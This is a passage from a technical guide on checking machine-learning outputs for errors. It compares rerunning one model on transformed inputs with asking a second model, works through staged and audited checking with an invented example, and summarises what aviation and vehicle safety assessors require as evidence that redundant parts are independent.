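| 150 | 350 | 0 | No errors added for $374 |
| 130 | 370 | 20 | $19.70 |
| 90 | 410 | 60 | $7.23 |
| 0 | 500 | 150 | $3.49 |

If a missed error costs $20, the rerun is barely worth adding in the second row and clearly worth adding in the third. Each check's catch rate is the same in every row, so testing the checks separately can't show whether the rerun is worth adding. The tester has to run both on the same labelled errors and count those that both miss. That count will usually be higher than it would be if the checks were independent.

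The order in which a user adds checks also matters. If the user starts with the rerun, adding the second model catches 150 to 300 more errors.

### Calling the second model for some items only

Xue and colleagues reduce the cost by calling the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. Their method has two stages:

1. The tested model answers the question ten times. If the answers hardly differ, the system accepts them, and if they differ greatly, it raises an alarm.
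2. For everything in between, the second model answers ten times too. The system raises an alarm if the two models' answers differ by more than another threshold.

Calling the second model selectively saves a modest number of calls. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, keeping 95% of the gain in AUROC required calling it on 72% of the questions in Natural Questions, 78.5% in TriviaQA and 86.5% in SQuAD. Keeping 70% of the gain still required calling it on 40% to 49% of the questions. The method also needs labelled examples to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions, and the thresholds carried over well to other questions from the same dataset.

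The total saving is smaller still because the tested model always answers ten times. If p is the share of questions that go to the second model, the computation relative to resampling alone is approximately

1 + p × (size of second model / size of tested model)

Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 7% to 14% of the total when the two models are the same size, and 12% to 25% when the second is ten times as large. A user might save more by skipping the first stage and asking the second model once, since Gorbett and Jana found that a single answer from a better model often beat ten answers from the first model.

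*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* raises a more serious objection. Hamidieh and colleagues found that a second opinion was most informative when the first model answered consistently, but a staged check may not use a second model in those cases. The two positions can be reconciled, because the method of Xue and colleagues sends every highly consistent answer to the second model if the user lowers the first threshold to zero. The dispute is therefore about which answers should go to the second model, and that can differ from task to task.

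The invented example shows what is at stake. The rerun agreed with the original answer on 9,515 items, of which 300 were errors, and disagreed on 485, of which 200 were errors. If the two checks are independent, the second model could have these effects:

| Items sent to the second model | Calls | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 285 |
| Where the rerun disagreed, to confirm the alarm | 485 | 140 | 11 |
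| Where the rerun agreed, to look for missed errors | 9,515 | 410 | 654 |
| All items, without the rerun | 10,000 | 350 | 380 |

Using the second model to confirm alarms takes few calls and removes nearly all the false alarms. But it also dismisses 60 real errors and can't find any of the 300 that the rerun missed. In this example, staging can reduce either the reviewing or the missed errors, but reducing the missed errors takes almost as many calls as checking everything.

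To choose a check for a real task, the user needs a labelled sample on which both models have answered every item. The user groups the items into bands by how consistent the first model's answers to each item are. In each band, the user counts the errors, the errors that the second model contradicts, and the false alarms the second model would raise. If the most consistent band contains few errors, or the second model repeats most of them, the user can safely leave that band out of the check. Users of strong models should not assume that this band is nearly free of errors, since it contained most of the errors in the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova.

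A random audit is a compromise for users who can't afford to check every consistent answer. In the invented example, sending a random 10% of the 9,515 agreed items to the second model takes about 950 calls and should expose about 21 errors and raise 37 false alarms. Multiplying the 21 by ten gives an estimate of about 210 such errors among all the agreed items. If the audit found none, the user could be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 30. The audit can't detect errors that both models share, so a person should also check a small random sample of the consistent answers on which both models agree.

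### What safety assessors ask for

Developers of vehicles and aircraft also have to convince an assessor. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. When a designer duplicates a function in independent parts to improve reliability, EASA asks for particular care to ensure that reliability does improve, for example by checking that parts that have to be independent make uncorrelated errors. The paper doesn't specify a statistic or threshold for this check.

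By that standard, one model on transformed inputs would almost certainly not count as two independent parts. If a model is wrong on 5% of items, an independent second run would be wrong on 5% of the first run's errors. In the invented example, the second run is wrong on 60% of them. Most second models, including the best second network in Machida's digit experiment, would also fail the test if it were applied literally.

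EASA also limits what a developer can gain from redundancy. Aviation standards grade software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. In conventional designs, two independent parts can sometimes each meet a less strict level than a single part would have to. In its paper, EASA doesn't allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, and says it will initially accept no such component containing items at level A or B.

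A draft standard has a similar limit. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, says that the first issue will go no higher than level C. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, the draft goes one level further than EASA. The draft defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more models together with the data processing they need, and treats them as a single entity for assurance. A model and the code that flips its images would fit within one constituent, and so could two different models. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

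A developer can still present a transformed rerun as a way to detect errors without calling it an independent part. In its paper, EASA asks applicants to list the ways a machine-learning component can fail and to evaluate how the system would detect each one. It also asks for a conservative estimate when the safety case needs a probability. In the invented example, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of errors that the rerun repeats is 64%, so the developer should assume that 64% of the model's errors go undetected. Since the model is wrong on 5% of items, that is 3.2% of all items. Assuming independence would give 0.25%, about a thirteenth of that.

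These rules may change. EASA (2026) has proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and the consultation on it closed in August 2026. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

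ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It includes guidance on applying ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics. ISO describes properties that can support a safety argument but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, and it plans to revise the document. A developer should therefore agree with the assessor on what evidence of independence is needed before choosing a design that depends on it.

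### A decision procedure

The following order puts the steps that can end the search early before the more expensive ones:

1. Estimate what a missed error costs, how many alarms people can review and how long the system can wait for an answer. Find out whether the data can leave the organisation and whether an assessor requires independence.
2. Collect labelled errors from the intended task. A few dozen can reveal a very poor check, but telling two similar checks apart may take several hundred.
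3. Measure how many errors the model's own confidence catches at an affordable false-alarm rate. If that is enough, neither check is necessary.
4. Test the available second models on the same items. For vision, an existing network on an ordinary computer will do, before anyone builds a version for the device. If one of them is much more accurate than the first model and affordable, use it as the main model and start again from step 3.
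5. Test several transformations, discard those that change the correct answer, and count the errors that survive each one and all of them.
6. Set the checks to the same false-alarm rate and compare the errors they catch, with a confidence interval for the difference. Then calculate the cost of each additional error, including reviews and setting up.
7. Add the other check only if the errors it catches beyond the first are worth its runs and its false alarms.
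8. After deployment, keep auditing a random share of the answers that raise no alarm. Repeat the measurements whenever anyone updates a model or changes its training.

Any of the following results should rule out a transformed rerun as the only check:

- It catches no more errors than the model's own confidence does at the same false-alarm rate.
- The most harmful errors survive, as the misread stop signs did in Machida's test, even if the average repeat rate is low.
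- Its false alarms exceed what people can review, and raising the threshold removes most of the catches.
- A second model catches clearly more errors at the same false-alarm rate, and the difference is worth more than the second model costs.
- An attacker can choose the inputs and try them on a copy of the model first.
- The safety case depends on the two answers having uncorrelated errors.
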